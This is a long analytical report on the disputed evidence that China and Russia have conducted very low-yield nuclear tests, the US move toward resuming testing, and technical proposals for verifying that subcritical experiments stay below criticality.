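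Satellite images have not settled the matter. Rodgers and Bermudez examined images of the site in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. Their institute found no unusual activity and no conclusive evidence of an explosion, according to Tandon (2026) in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*. Other analysts have seen new tunnels and drilling at Lop Nur in recent years. One of them, Renny Babiarz, thinks two of the new shafts are most likely for nuclear explosions. If Babiarz is right, that would support DiNanno's claim about preparations, but it would be little evidence of a test in June 2020.

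SWP considers the evidence inconclusive but leans towards a nuclear test. It multiplies ten tons by 20 to 40 and argues that the resulting 200 to 400 tons would be too much for a lawful chemical experiment. The argument is circular, because the event reaches hundreds of tons only if one already assumes a decoupled explosion. SWP also suggests that the second tremor was the cavity collapsing. That is possible if the published locations are wrong, but a cavity that muffled the explosion well should have suffered little damage.

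### What would settle it

The published evidence supports the early steps of the American case much better than the later ones.

| Claim | Basis | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The ground shook at 09:18 UTC | Measured by the IMS and confirmed by NORSAR | Already well supported |
| The magnitude was 2.75 | Calculated from the Makanchi recording | Recordings from closer stations |
| It happened at the test site | Inferred, with a large margin of error | Recordings from closer stations |
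| It was an explosion | Inferred from the mix of waves | Recordings from several directions |
| The explosion was nuclear | No published measurement | Radioactive gas or debris |
| A cavity hid a much larger yield | No published measurement | Signs of the cavity itself |

China could help with the first half of the table by releasing its seismic data, which it has not done. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have data from their own large network, which is mostly closed to outsiders. Yeaw also complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site.

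The US government may have evidence it has not published. Science mentions intercepted conversations, pictures of equipment and air samples from American aircraft as possible evidence, but officials have not said they have any. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether there was intelligence beyond the seismic readings. The public record makes an explosion near Lop Nur plausible, but the claim that it was a nuclear test depends on evidence that the government has not made public and may not have.

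### Why nobody can inspect the site

The treaty provides for on-site inspections, but at least 30 of the 51 member states on its executive council must approve them, and the council will exist only once the treaty is in force. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that the treaty's procedure for asking another government to explain a suspicious event is also not yet available. Yeaw dismissed the treaty as "a fig leaf" because of the monitoring gap, while Floyd saw the gap as a reason to bring the treaty into force.

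An inspection team could look for a cavity by measuring small changes in gravity or in how well the ground conducts electricity, or by sending vibrations through the ground. It could also sample the soil for gases. One of the most useful is argon-37, which forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion hit the surrounding rock. Half of it decays every 35 days. Nearly 60 such periods had passed by the time DiNanno spoke, so none would have been left to find.

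The uncertain location would have hampered an inspection even in 2020. The treaty's protocol limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres in any direction, so one inspection could not have covered both places Floyd gave. Inspectors would have needed better seismic data before they arrived.

### The Nevada experiment of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground at its Nevada site to learn how to detect muffled, or "decoupled", nuclear tests. NNSA (2026) announced the experiment the same day and said it focused on decoupled explosions of the type China had conducted in 2020, treating the Chinese test as established fact.

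The explosion took place in P Tunnel, in the northern part of the site. Accelerometers and seismometers measured the shaking, infrasound sensors recorded low-pitched sound in the air, and other instruments measured electromagnetic signals and the weather. The team also used radioactive tracers, with samplers to detect them. Tracers can show how gas from an explosion travels through rock, which matters because escaping gas might be the only sign that a muffled test was nuclear.

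NNSA will use the measurements to check its computer models and improve the software that searches for explosions. Its announcement does not give the amount of explosive, the size of the chamber or any results. The data could narrow the range of plausible decoupling factors, although Nevada's rock differs from the granite at Lop Nur and chemical explosives release their energy more slowly than a nuclear device does.

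Russia and others had already questioned similar American experiments in 2023 and 2024. A foreign seismologist who detected the new explosion would have seen a weak signal from a tunnel at a nuclear test site, and would have had to rely on NNSA's word that the explosive was chemical.

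## What have Washington and Moscow accused each other of, and on what evidence?

The United States accuses Russia of conducting very small nuclear tests since 1996, which would break the zero-yield standard. Russia denies this and has raised questions about American work in the Nevada tunnels. Neither government has published a measurement proving its suspicions. The dispute still contributed to an American presidential order to resume testing, and Russia's president responded by telling his military to prepare options.

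### The tremor of August 1997

A tremor near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997 at first looked suspicious to American officials. Ralph Alewine, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear treaties, said that the event had "explosive characteristics" and occurred near the test range. It turned out to have been under the Kara Sea, an unlikely place for a nuclear test. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, still quotes Alewine as evidence without mentioning the corrected location.

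American suspicions persisted, partly because Russian weapon scientists kept talking about hydronuclear experiments. In April 1999 Viktor Mikhailov, then a deputy minister of atomic energy, said that Russia would conduct them at its test site with "practically no release of nuclear energy". A 2000 book by Russian weapon designers described numerous hydronuclear experiments at Novaya Zemlya since 1994. In November 2003 Georgy Rykovanov, who directed the warhead laboratory at Chelyabinsk, reportedly told his American hosts at Livermore that Russia was doing such experiments at yields too low to detect.

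Some of these statements are weaker evidence against Russia than they look. Russia did not accept a zero-yield ban until May 1996, so hydronuclear experiments in 1994 and 1995 broke no promise. A retired Russian general, Vladimir Belous, dated one series to those years and put its total yield at 10 kilograms of TNT. Mikhailov was talking about the future, and according to Schneider, the CIA titled a May 1999 brief about him "Mikhaylov Pressing for Hydronuclear Experiment". That suggests he did not yet have permission, although a Russian press report that year claimed President Yeltsin had given it.

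Rykovanov's remark is harder to explain away, because Russia had ratified the test ban treaty by 2003, but the published version is second-hand. The New York Times reported in 2001 that some American intelligence analysts had concluded that Russia was secretly detonating small nuclear devices, which implies that the analysts were divided.

### General Ashley's charge

On 29 May 2019, Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), said at the Hudson Institute in Washington that Russia "probably is not adhering" to its testing moratorium in a way consistent with zero yield. When a reporter asked whether Russia was carrying out nuclear explosions or had merely set up its test site so that it could, Ashley would say only that Russia had the "capability", according to *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (Kimball, 2019).

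Capability is very weak evidence of a violation, since the United States could also exceed the legal limit in an experiment in its Nevada tunnels. Tim Morrison, a White House official at the same event, tried to clarify the charge by saying that Russia had taken actions that contradicted its own statements about its treaty obligations, but he did not describe those actions. On 13 June the DIA went further, saying the US government had assessed that Russia had conducted nuclear weapons tests "that have created nuclear yield".

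Kimball objected that the DIA did not state its level of confidence or say whether its assessment was a joint one by the intelligence agencies. He also pointed to December 2015 testimony by Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state for arms control, who told a congressional committee that only North Korea had tested with a nuclear yield "within this century". Her statement did not cover 1996 to 2000. She and the DIA could both be right if the Russian tests took place in those years, or if the agencies learned of later ones after she spoke.

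Ashley's claim that Russia had not affirmed the zero-yield standard was weaker. In 2017 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, had co-written an article describing the treaty as banning nuclear explosions "whatever the yield". Ashley admitted that he did not know about it. But Ryabkov was describing the treaty, and the Hoover Institution notes that when Russia talks about its own moratorium, it does not specify what it counts as a test.

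Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called the accusation "a crude provocation", and Ryabkov said that Russia was fully complying with both the treaty and its moratorium.

### How the official wording changed

Each year the State Department reports to Congress on whether other countries keep their arms control promises. It added the charge against Russia in 2019 and has worded it differently almost every year since.

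| Edition | The State Department's position on Russia |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | No charge of breaking the zero-yield standard |
| August 2019 | Repeats the DIA's statement that Russian tests created nuclear yield |
| June 2020 | Russian "experiments" have created nuclear yield; the number of supercritical ones in 2019, "if any", is unknown |
| April 2021 | Russia has conducted very low-yield tests inconsistent with the standard |
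| April 2022 | Some activities since 1996 "have demonstrated a failure to adhere to the zero-yield standard" |
| April 2023 | Raises the issue again |
| April 2024 | The United States "remains concerned", citing secrecy and issues it had identified earlier |
| April 2025 | "No new adherence issues", with a reference to earlier reports |

(The 2021 entry follows the summary in The Foreign Service Journal (2026), and the 2023 entry rests on Schneider's count of the reports that raised the matter.)

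The 2020 wording is weaker than it sounds, because even a lawful subcritical experiment creates a trace of "nuclear yield" in the strict sense. American officials probably meant more than a trace, but they admitted they did not know whether Russia had conducted any supercritical experiments the previous year. The same report raised the possibility that nuclear energy was escaping from the steel containers Russia used. Such an escape would matter under the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which is in force and requires countries to give notice of tests.

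The 2022 report makes the clearest accusation, because it describes a past failure. It gives no date, place or yield, and the State Department put further information in a classified annex. The department also wrote that Russia's experiments had improved its weapons "regardless of whether" they met the zero-yield standard, so this claim could be true even if every experiment had been legal.

Officials have since gone further in speeches than in the published reports. In November 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the CIA had confirmed to him its assessment that Russia and China had both conducted supercritical tests. He added that these tests were "not historic", meaning they belonged to current modernisation programmes. In his February 2026 speech accusing China, DiNanno also said the compliance reports had found that Russia was conducting supercritical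 tests. ExchangeMonitor noted that he did not elaborate.

Rusten expected the State Department to include DiNanno's new allegations in its 2026 compliance report. The department does not appear to have published that report by early December.

### Russia's questions about Nevada

Russia and other countries have questioned two chemical explosions that the United States set off in a Nevada tunnel, in October 2023 and May 2024. The United States said the experiments would improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions around the world. This explanation is plausible, but a government might also give it to hide a small nuclear test.

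Russian officials have complained mostly about American secrecy, the unratified treaty and preparations to test again. They have not accused the United States of a particular illegal explosion the way DiNanno accused China.

In autumn 2023 CNN reported that satellite images showed Russia, China and the United States all expanding their nuclear test sites, with new tunnels under mountains, new roads and new storage buildings. This gave each country reason to worry about the others. The United States has publicly explained its construction. The NNSA is making room for larger machines and plans more subcritical experiments. Russia and China may have similar reasons, but they have published much less about them.

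### Why Russia withdrew its ratification

Russia finished withdrawing its ratification of the treaty in November 2023, soon after CNN published the pictures. According to Rusten, Russian officials justified the decision by the need to "maintain parity" with the United States, which has signed the treaty but never ratified it. This justification did not depend on anything Americans had done in Nevada. Officials also promised that Russia would not test unless the United States did.

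After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some Russian commentators argued for a nuclear explosion, first as a warning to Western governments and later as part of a plan to make them stop arming Ukraine. The purpose would have been political, and the Russian government did not adopt the idea.

The withdrawal made little practical difference, but it left Russia relying more on its moratorium, the promise whose limits it has described least clearly.

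### "On an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025, minutes before meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump announced on social media that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons. He cited "other countries' testing programs" and said the United States would test "on an equal basis", starting immediately. The NNSA, not the Pentagon, runs nuclear tests, and CNN's *Department of Energy officials to meet with White House* (2025) reported that the announcement caused confusion there.

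It was unclear which foreign tests Trump meant. President Putin had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion. In a television interview, Trump said he had raised the subject because Russia had announced a test, and added that North Korea was "testing constantly". North Korea's last nuclear explosion was in 2017, though it has tested many missiles since. Trump may have been confusing missile tests with nuclear explosions, although Senator Tom Cotton and the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, defended his claim and took it to mean explosions.

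Energy Secretary Chris Wright gave the mildest reading of the post. Three days after it appeared, he said on Fox News that the United States was planning "system tests", which he described as "noncritical" explosions. Under that reading, the laboratories could continue what they were already doing. CNN's sources said Wright, laboratory officials and the head of the NNSA planned to talk the president out of nuclear explosions. The Energy Department disputed this, and a White House official said nothing had been ruled out. Another told CNN that Trump was being "purposefully vague".

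Schneider thinks Wright was repeating material from his department's staff and that Trump clearly meant nuclear explosions. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also spoke as if Trump meant explosions. Vance said it was sometimes necessary to test the arsenal to make sure it worked.

On 17 February 2026 Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw explained the order quite differently from Wright. He said that an "equal basis" meant matching what others had already done, not returning to huge explosions in the atmosphere, and that for the standard people should "look no further than China or Russia". When he mentioned that both countries denied testing, he said, according to TASS, "The facts are the facts." He left the timing to Trump. RFE/RL reported his position that Washington would not keep to strict zero yield if its rivals did not.

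Yeaw's standard sets no clear limit on yield. The Hoover Institution points out that matching a hydronuclear test might mean a test of up to about two kilograms of TNT, while matching the alleged Chinese test of 2020 could mean ten tons or more, at least 5,000 times as much. The administration has not published an estimate of Russian yields, so nobody outside it can work out how large an equivalent American test would be.

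Yeaw said that the United States would not remain at "an intolerable disadvantage", repeating an old argument. Paul Robinson, the director of the Sandia laboratory, used the same words in 1999 when he warned senators about keeping to zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection. The Hoover Institution observes that no American official has argued for new tests on technical grounds. Officials have argued only for equality with countries they say are already testing.

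### Does American law allow a test?

Congress wrote a similar idea of reciprocity into the 1992 moratorium law. According to the Congressional Research Service, a test by any foreign state after September 1996 would lift the American ban, and India and Pakistan both tested in 1998. Trump therefore does not need to prove that Russia cheated before ordering a test.

If India and Pakistan had not tested, the accusation against Russia would have had direct legal consequences. American officials would have had to decide whether an experiment equivalent to a few grams of TNT counted as a foreign nuclear test. Under the American zero-yield standard, it would have counted if the reaction was supercritical. Mikhailov, who treated anything below a ton as a laboratory experiment, would have said it did not count. This kind of trigger clause works well for an open explosion but badly for an alleged secret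 one.

A US test faces other obstacles. The United States is still a signatory of the test ban treaty, and a test could face lawsuits and opposition in Congress. Kimball also says, in a speech published by the Arms Control Association, that the 1974 treaty requires 200 days' notice.

### The response in Moscow, and where things stand

In early November 2025, Putin reacted to Trump's post by publicly ordering his military to develop options for resuming tests. His spokesman said Russia still stood by its moratorium but would test if the United States did. Both governments have thus said they would match the other's testing. If they mean it, a mistaken belief by either one that the other has tested could start a real series of tests.

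At the United Nations that autumn, the United States voted for the first time against the annual resolution supporting the test ban treaty. The vote was 168 to one, with three abstentions. Russia and China, the two governments the United States had accused of cheating, voted in favour, though their votes are not evidence that they comply with the treaty.

An internal NNSA planning document from February 2026 sets the end of 2028 as the deadline for carrying out the president's testing directive, according to Kimball's speech of 9 October. Neither the agency nor the White House had explained what sort of test that would involve. In July, the Russian Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, treated American talk of testing as a sign that Washington meant to disregard the treaty, according to RT's *Захарова назвала тревожным сигналом заявления США о возможных ядерных испытаниях* (2026).

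On 24 September Russia's foreign ministry said that the country was still observing the nuclear testing moratorium that the Soviet Union began in 1990 (RIA Novosti, *Россия соблюдает мораторий на ядерные испытания, заявил МИД*, 2026). The same day it warned that American preparations to resume testing threatened the moratorium (Sputnik Brasil, *Rússia alerta para preparativos dos EUA para retomar testes nucleares*, 2026). In August the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, had criticised the threats on both sides, telling the General Assembly that "even contemplating such a course is dangerous" (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

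The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports that Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). They also reaffirmed the Cold War formula that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which does not cover testing.

### Schneider's case and Kimball's

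Schneider also argues that Russia had good reasons to test. He quotes John Foster, a former director of Livermore, who said that tests below one ton could give high confidence in how a weapon would perform at low yield. According to a declassified CIA report, Mikhailov considered hydronuclear experiments far more useful than subcritical ones for developing weapons.

Some of Schneider's other evidence is weaker. He cites Russian press reports of a new warhead weighing 100 kilograms with a yield of about 100 kilotons, and says Russia could not have made such an improvement without testing. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, disagrees. Even if Schneider is right, tests with yields of a few kilograms could not have proved such a warhead. Russia would have needed explosions of several kilotons, much larger than those the State Department accuses it of. Schneider believes Russia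 could hide such explosions by muffling them in cavities away from the test site, but the National Research Council thought in 2012 that the United States would probably detect them.

Schneider also repeats a story from Boris Litvinov, a Soviet weapon designer, about blowing up hydronuclear devices in shallow trenches and covering the remains with a bulldozer. He calls this a clear violation of the 1963 treaty, which banned explosions in the atmosphere. But the quotation is undated, and the known Soviet series took place between 1958 and 1963, so the experiments may have come before the treaty took effect.

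Kimball argued in 2019 that the Trump administration had made a serious accusation without publishing credible evidence. He suspected that new political appointees had reinterpreted old intelligence. He also pointed out that Russian officials had told their parliament in 2000 that the treaty banned hydronuclear experiments. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, a Federation of American Scientists commentary, also described the 2020 report as offering little evidence.

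His suspicion about political appointees has become less convincing. The Biden administration supported the test ban treaty and had no obvious wish to help the treaty's opponents, yet it kept the charge and stated it more firmly in 2022. Russia's promises are also weak evidence, because a cheating government would make the same promises.

Kimball also argues that very small tests are not militarily useful to experienced countries. Siegfried Hecker, the former Los Alamos director, thought that if Russia was conducting them, the most likely purpose was to keep existing weapons safe and reliable. Both points are good reasons for the United States not to respond with its own tests, but they do not show that Russia has refrained from testing. A laboratory might run experiments of modest value if it thought nobody would notice.

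Russia has probably carried out at least a few supercritical experiments since 1996. The best public evidence is Rykovanov's reported admission and the fact that two very different American administrations reached the same conclusion. Neither is close to proof, and both administrations may have relied on the same classified material. The public evidence is much better for the years around 2000 than for the present, and it does not support claims that Russia has secretly tested new strategic warheads.

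### How much can a new tunnel prove?

Pictures of digging at a test site are among the few pieces of evidence that outsiders can examine for themselves, but they prove very little. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows why:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if Russia cheats ÷ chance of it if Russia does not)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Russia is conducting illegal tests. If it is, there is a 95 percent chance that satellite images will show new tunnels. The chance is 90 percent even if Russia is obeying the rules, because lawful subcritical experiments need tunnels too. Seeing new tunnels therefore multiplies the odds of illegal testing by 95/90, or about 1.06. The odds rise from 0.43 to 0.45, which raises the probability from 30 to 31 percent.

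The table applies the same calculation to other evidence, each time starting from 30 percent. All the numbers are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if Russia cheats | Chance if it does not | New probability of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tunnels | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| An official denial | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| An American accusation without published data | 80% | 30% | 53% |
| A neutron reading above the legal limit | 90% | 1% | 97% |

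More pictures would not help much. An analyst who mistakenly treated ten pictures of the same digging as independent clues would raise the estimate from 30 to 42 percent. The accusation changes the estimate more, but its effect depends on how likely the American government would be to make it if Russia were innocent. People who trust American intelligence will put that chance well below 30 percent, while people who remember its mistakes may put it higher.

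Seeing the tunnels should barely change anyone's estimate of the probability that Russia is cheating. Someone who starts at 10 percent stays close to 10, and someone who starts at 70 goes to 71, so supporters and critics of the treaty can study the same evidence and still disagree. There are reasonable grounds for starting fairly high. In its April 2025 compliance report, the State Department (2025) also assessed that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, in violation of another treaty, though a sceptic would give this less weight because it is also an American judgement. In the same report, the department acknowledged that it had difficulty distinguishing some of Iran's permitted biological research from prohibited work, which is much the same problem as the tunnels pose.

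A Russian analyst has to make the same calculation about Nevada. New tunnels there are almost as likely if the work is lawful as if it is illegal, so in 2023 they should hardly have changed anyone's mind. Since then, an American president has ordered tests, and one of his senior officials has said that Washington will not keep to strict zero yield if others do not. A Russian analyst who sees the same digging today has good reason to be more suspicious from the start, even if the work has not changed.

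## Could visits and instruments show that an experiment stayed legal?

American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988. A Soviet team was at the Nevada site for an American test on 17 August, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), and an American team was at Semipalatinsk for a Soviet test on 14 September. The two governments wanted these explosions, known as the Joint Verification Experiment, to settle how to check compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. The treaty entered into force in 1990.

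### What made 1988 possible

The Reagan administration had argued that distant seismic stations could not measure Soviet yields accurately enough. It preferred CORRTEX, a method in which a team lowers a cable into a hole near the nuclear device. The shock wave crushes the cable, and electrical pulses show how fast it shortens. According to *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods*, larger explosions produce faster shock waves at first, so the speed indicates the yield. Pound and Kent (1990), in *Yield Determination Uncertainties Using the Strong-Shock Algorithim*, applied the method to forty explosions and found an uncertainty of roughly 26 percent for yields above 40 kilotons, or about 40 kilotons either way at the treaty's limit of 150 kilotons.

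A second White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) called CORRTEX nonintrusive, even though the method puts foreign technicians next to a country's bomb. Both governments could accept this because they were testing openly, so neither had to prove that it wasn't testing. They also had an unfinished treaty with a numerical limit, and each side opened its site for only one explosion.

A zero-yield ban has none of these advantages. A forbidden test might release the energy of a gram of TNT, about a hundred billion times less than the 1974 limit, and the host would deny that it was a test.

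### Notices and tours

The test ban treaty does not require countries to declare their experiments. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) lists only a voluntary measure, which lets governments tell the CTBTO about chemical explosions that its stations might mistake for nuclear ones. The United States does this for large chemical explosions in Nevada. According to *Remarks by NNSA Deputy Administrator for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation Corey Hinderstein* (Hinderstein, 2023), the NNSA notifies the CTBTO in advance so that it can make sure the relevant stations are running, and publishes data afterwards.

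The United States has given less precise notice of its subcritical experiments. In June 2023 officials said it had conducted 33 so far and planned two more in the 2024 fiscal year. Only one took place, and the NNSA has not said whether another has followed.

The United States has also let many outsiders see the Nevada site. Trainee inspectors and CTBTO staff from 32 countries practised there in May 2016, and a group of diplomats visited that October. In April 2023 officials took Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, underground to see the "zero room", where the subcritical experiments take place. Researchers toured the tunnels that November, and they also wrote *New confidence-building measures can reduce tensions around subcritical tests* for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

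These visits show that the United States is not hiding the laboratory, but they reveal little about what happens during an experiment. Jones and von Hippel point out in *Transparency Measures for Subcritical Experiments Under the CTBT* (1997) that the government designed the facility for hydronuclear tests, which are now forbidden. A visitor who sees an empty steel vessel cannot tell whether it will hold a subcritical experiment or a hydronuclear one.

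### Hruby's offer

Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, proposed going further in a speech in Vienna on 19 June 2023. She said the United States was open to "reciprocal observation with radiation detection equipment at each other's subcritical experiments" (Hruby 2023, *Remarks by NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby at the CTBT*). She also suggested releasing video, and eventually letting observers watch from a control room and keep track of the detectors. That September, the United States proposed reciprocal visits to nuclear test sites, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

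By mid-October neither Russia nor China had accepted or rejected Hruby's offer, and the United States had not sent a formal written proposal, according to *Reducing Tensions Over Nuclear Testing at Very Low Yield* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and von Hippel, 2023). In an interview with Kimball and Giacomo (2023), *Managing an Arsenal Without Nuclear Testing*, Hruby said the Russians had made some comments, but that the response felt "more like a challenge than like a discussion". She said others wanted the United States to offer more, while she wanted to see some interest before her staff worked out the details.

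Hruby was unusually frank about why foreign governments might be suspicious, saying it was "not a completely unreasonable thing" to believe something was going on when a country was mining at a former test site.

### The sign of one number

A detector could in principle settle the legal question by showing whether a chain reaction grows or dies away. Physicists describe this with a number called α (alpha):

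dN/dt = αN

N is the number of neutrons in the plutonium, and the left side is how fast N is changing. α is negative while the plutonium is subcritical and positive while it is supercritical. If k is the average number of new fissions per fission and τ is the time between generations, then α = (ln k) / τ, so α changes sign as k passes 1.

Suppose a short burst leaves 10,000 neutrons in the plutonium, each generation lasts a hundredth of a microsecond, and k stays constant.

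| k | α (per microsecond) | Neutrons after one microsecond | Legal under the American standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −10.5 | Almost none | Yes |
| 0.99 | −1.0 | 3,660 | Yes |
| 0.999 | −0.1 | 9,050 | Yes |
| 1.001 | +0.1 | 11,050 | No |
| 1.01 | +1.0 | 27,050 | No |
| 1.1 | +9.5 | About 138 million | No |

The answer is obvious at either end of the table, but close to k = 1 the detector must record enough particles to distinguish a real rise or fall from chance. A detector of 100 square centimetres, two metres away, intercepts only about one particle in 5,000. Jones and von Hippel's 1997 calculation used a commercial neutron source that would cause at most 15 million fissions, so about 3,500 gamma rays would reach such a detector. Newer American experiments should cause about 10 billion fissions, according to de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues, so about two million gamma rays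 would reach it if none were lost in the vessel wall.

Gamma rays are better for this measurement than neutrons because they all travel at the speed of light and cover the two metres in about 7 billionths of a second. Neutrons have a wide range of speeds, and some of the slowest would arrive after the experiment was over, which would blur the curve.

The result also depends on when the host fires the neutron burst. In a real implosion, α rises as the explosive squeezes the plutonium and falls as the metal expands. If the burst comes too early, the count will fall even if the plutonium becomes supercritical a moment later. The visitors would need proof that the burst coincided with the greatest compression, but the host wants to hide when that happens. Even Britain and France conceal the timing of their X-ray flashes from each other at EPURE.

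### A device that answers only yes or no

The full curve of α over time could help a foreign weapon designer because it depends on the mass, density and composition of the plutonium and on any surrounding material that reflects neutrons. De Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, note that such details rarely appear in unclassified work.

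Hruby thought secrecy would be manageable because the experiments used "just material samples", not weapons. Secrecy may become harder to manage, since Los Alamos expects to use its new X-ray machine on full weapon assemblies.

A device could instead record the curve internally, check whether α ever rose above zero, show a green light if it did not or a red light if it did, and erase the data. After a legal experiment, the visitors would see a green light and learn only that the host's declaration was true.

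The host would worry that the device secretly kept the data, and the visitors would worry that the host had rigged it to show green. One solution is for both sides to build ten identical copies together from simple parts. Just before the experiment, the visitors choose one at random to use, then take the other nine apart. If the host had rigged one copy, there would be a 10 percent chance that it was used in the experiment and a 90 percent chance that the visitors took it apart. Afterwards, the host destroys the copy that processed the secret data. Both sides could also feed the device artificial signals beforehand to check that it shows red when it should.

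Researchers have built parts of such a system for checking warheads. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography*, tested an analog "information barrier" on a thin tungsten plate, and its readings agreed well with those of an ordinary digital recorder. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) proposes hiding the secret information before the detector records anything. The host puts an object of secret thickness in the neutron beam along with the warhead part, so the detector measures only the combination. Inspectors then compare the result with the result for a part they trust. An experiment in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) tested whether such a system could catch a fake, but not whether it kept the information secret.

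These systems would need many changes to work for subcritical experiments. Inspectors can measure a stationary warhead part for minutes and compare it with another one, but a subcritical experiment is over in microseconds, destroys its plutonium, and has no trusted copy for comparison.

An accident could also trigger a red light. Chalmers and Wingo cite declassified American intelligence documents about a Chinese hydronuclear experiment that went out of control in 1993. A host might therefore want a rule for handling accidents before agreeing to let a rival install a detector.

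### Measuring the total radiation

A simpler approach is to measure the total radiation emitted. Jones and von Hippel calculated how much a detector two metres away would receive.

| Experiment | Nuclear yield (TNT equivalent) | Neutrons per square centimetre |
|---|---|---|
| Subcritical, k = 0.8 | 2.3 billionths of a gram | 1.2 |
| k = 1 for a full microsecond | 0.09 millionths of a gram | 38 |
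| Supercritical, one gram | 1 gram | About 300 million |
| Hydronuclear test at the old four-pound limit | 1.8 kilograms | About 600 billion |

The second row is a deliberately high estimate of what a subcritical experiment could produce. Even so, a one-gram test would send out several million times as many neutrons, so the visitors would not need the curve of α, and a mistake about the timing would matter much less.

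The host could try to block the radiation. Half a metre of lithium hydride would cut the neutron energy reaching the detector by a factor of about 8,000, but the gamma-ray energy only by a factor of 3. A mixture of steel, water and boron would cut the neutron energy by a factor of about 800 and the gamma-ray energy by about 1,700. No shield that Jones and von Hippel studied could make a four-pound test look subcritical, though they thought a carefully layered one might hide a one-gram test.

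This method becomes less decisive as neutron sources improve. The planned American experiments would yield about a tenth of a milligram, roughly a thousand times the upper limit Jones and von Hippel calculated in 1997. They would still be subcritical, because the higher yield comes from a stronger burst of neutrons. But a one-gram test would then have only 10,000 times the yield of a legal experiment, so a host could more easily use shielding to hide the difference. Visitors would have to know how strong the source was to work out how much radiation a legal experiment could produce.

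### Checking the vessel months later

Inspectors could check an experiment after it took place, because fission leaves radioactive products in the steel vessel and their gamma rays pass through its wall. In a 2026 study, de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues simulated 66 million measurements from a detector 20 centimetres outside a vessel, taken between a month and a year after an experiment. They trained a computer model to estimate the yield without being given the mass of plutonium, the thickness of the vessel or the exact date. The model's average error was 12.4 percent.

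Their model can also output only whether the yield was above a limit, which would help if the host considered the exact yield secret. With a limit of 10 kilograms, it would wrongly clear 2 percent of 13-kilogram tests and wrongly flag 13 percent of 9-kilogram tests. These results come entirely from simulations, and a real vessel might contain materials that the researchers did not model.

The larger difficulty is that the gamma rays show the yield but don't directly show the sign of α. The researchers say that a yield above a few tens of grams proves that a test was supercritical. A typical subcritical experiment yields a tenth of a milligram. An experiment with a yield between those two values could be legal or illegal, depending on the neutron source and other details.

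They suggest that governments might therefore discuss a yield limit, which would be easier to check. This is technically reasonable, but it would reopen the argument over thresholds that negotiators ended in 1996, and would probably legalise some supercritical tests.

### Cheating around the detector

Jones and von Hippel considered how a host might interfere with the equipment by cutting the power, substituting a false signal, moving the detector, or destroying it with explosives just before the experiment. They proposed a battery-powered device to record any interruption, and a signal sent along the cable about ten times a second that would set off an alarm if it stopped. A rigid steel pipe could hold the detector in place and protect it from the blast. Seismic sensors in the corridor could show where the explosion occurred.

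Stopping a host from conducting illegal experiments somewhere else is much harder. Visitors could see a genuine subcritical experiment, and after they left the host could conduct an illegal one in another tunnel. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2023 and proposed watching every tunnel and shaft that vessels or plutonium could pass through, marking each vessel so that inspectors could recognise it, and placing seismic stations on the site to record explosions. Hosts would also have to stop burying vessels in concrete before inspectors had examined them.

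Seismic stations cannot identify a tiny nuclear yield, but they would detect the chemical explosive, so inspectors could compare the number of explosions with the number of vessels declared. This would cover one test site but not a small experiment at a secret laboratory elsewhere. Such an experiment would not have to be underground, because the Soviet Union's "Kolba" vessels could contain explosions of up to 50 kilograms of TNT.

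Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a country is cheating (all numbers here are invented). If a cheating country nearly always behaves while visitors are present, it might have a 95 percent chance of passing, compared with 99.9 percent for an honest country. A clean result would then lower the analyst's estimate only to 29 percent. If monitoring the tunnels and counting vessels cut the cheating country's chance of passing to 30 percent, a clean result would lower the estimate to 11 percent. A good detector is therefore much more useful when inspectors can also account for experiments they did not attend.

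### Who gives up more?

Equal access would burden some countries more than others. The United States is spending more than $2 billion on equipment to study experiments that produce very little radiation. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues speculate that if Russia and China are conducting supercritical tests, it may be because those tests are easier to measure without such equipment. If so, accepting detectors would require them to buy the equipment or give up the data. China, with its small record of past tests, might also reveal more about how its designers work than the United States would.

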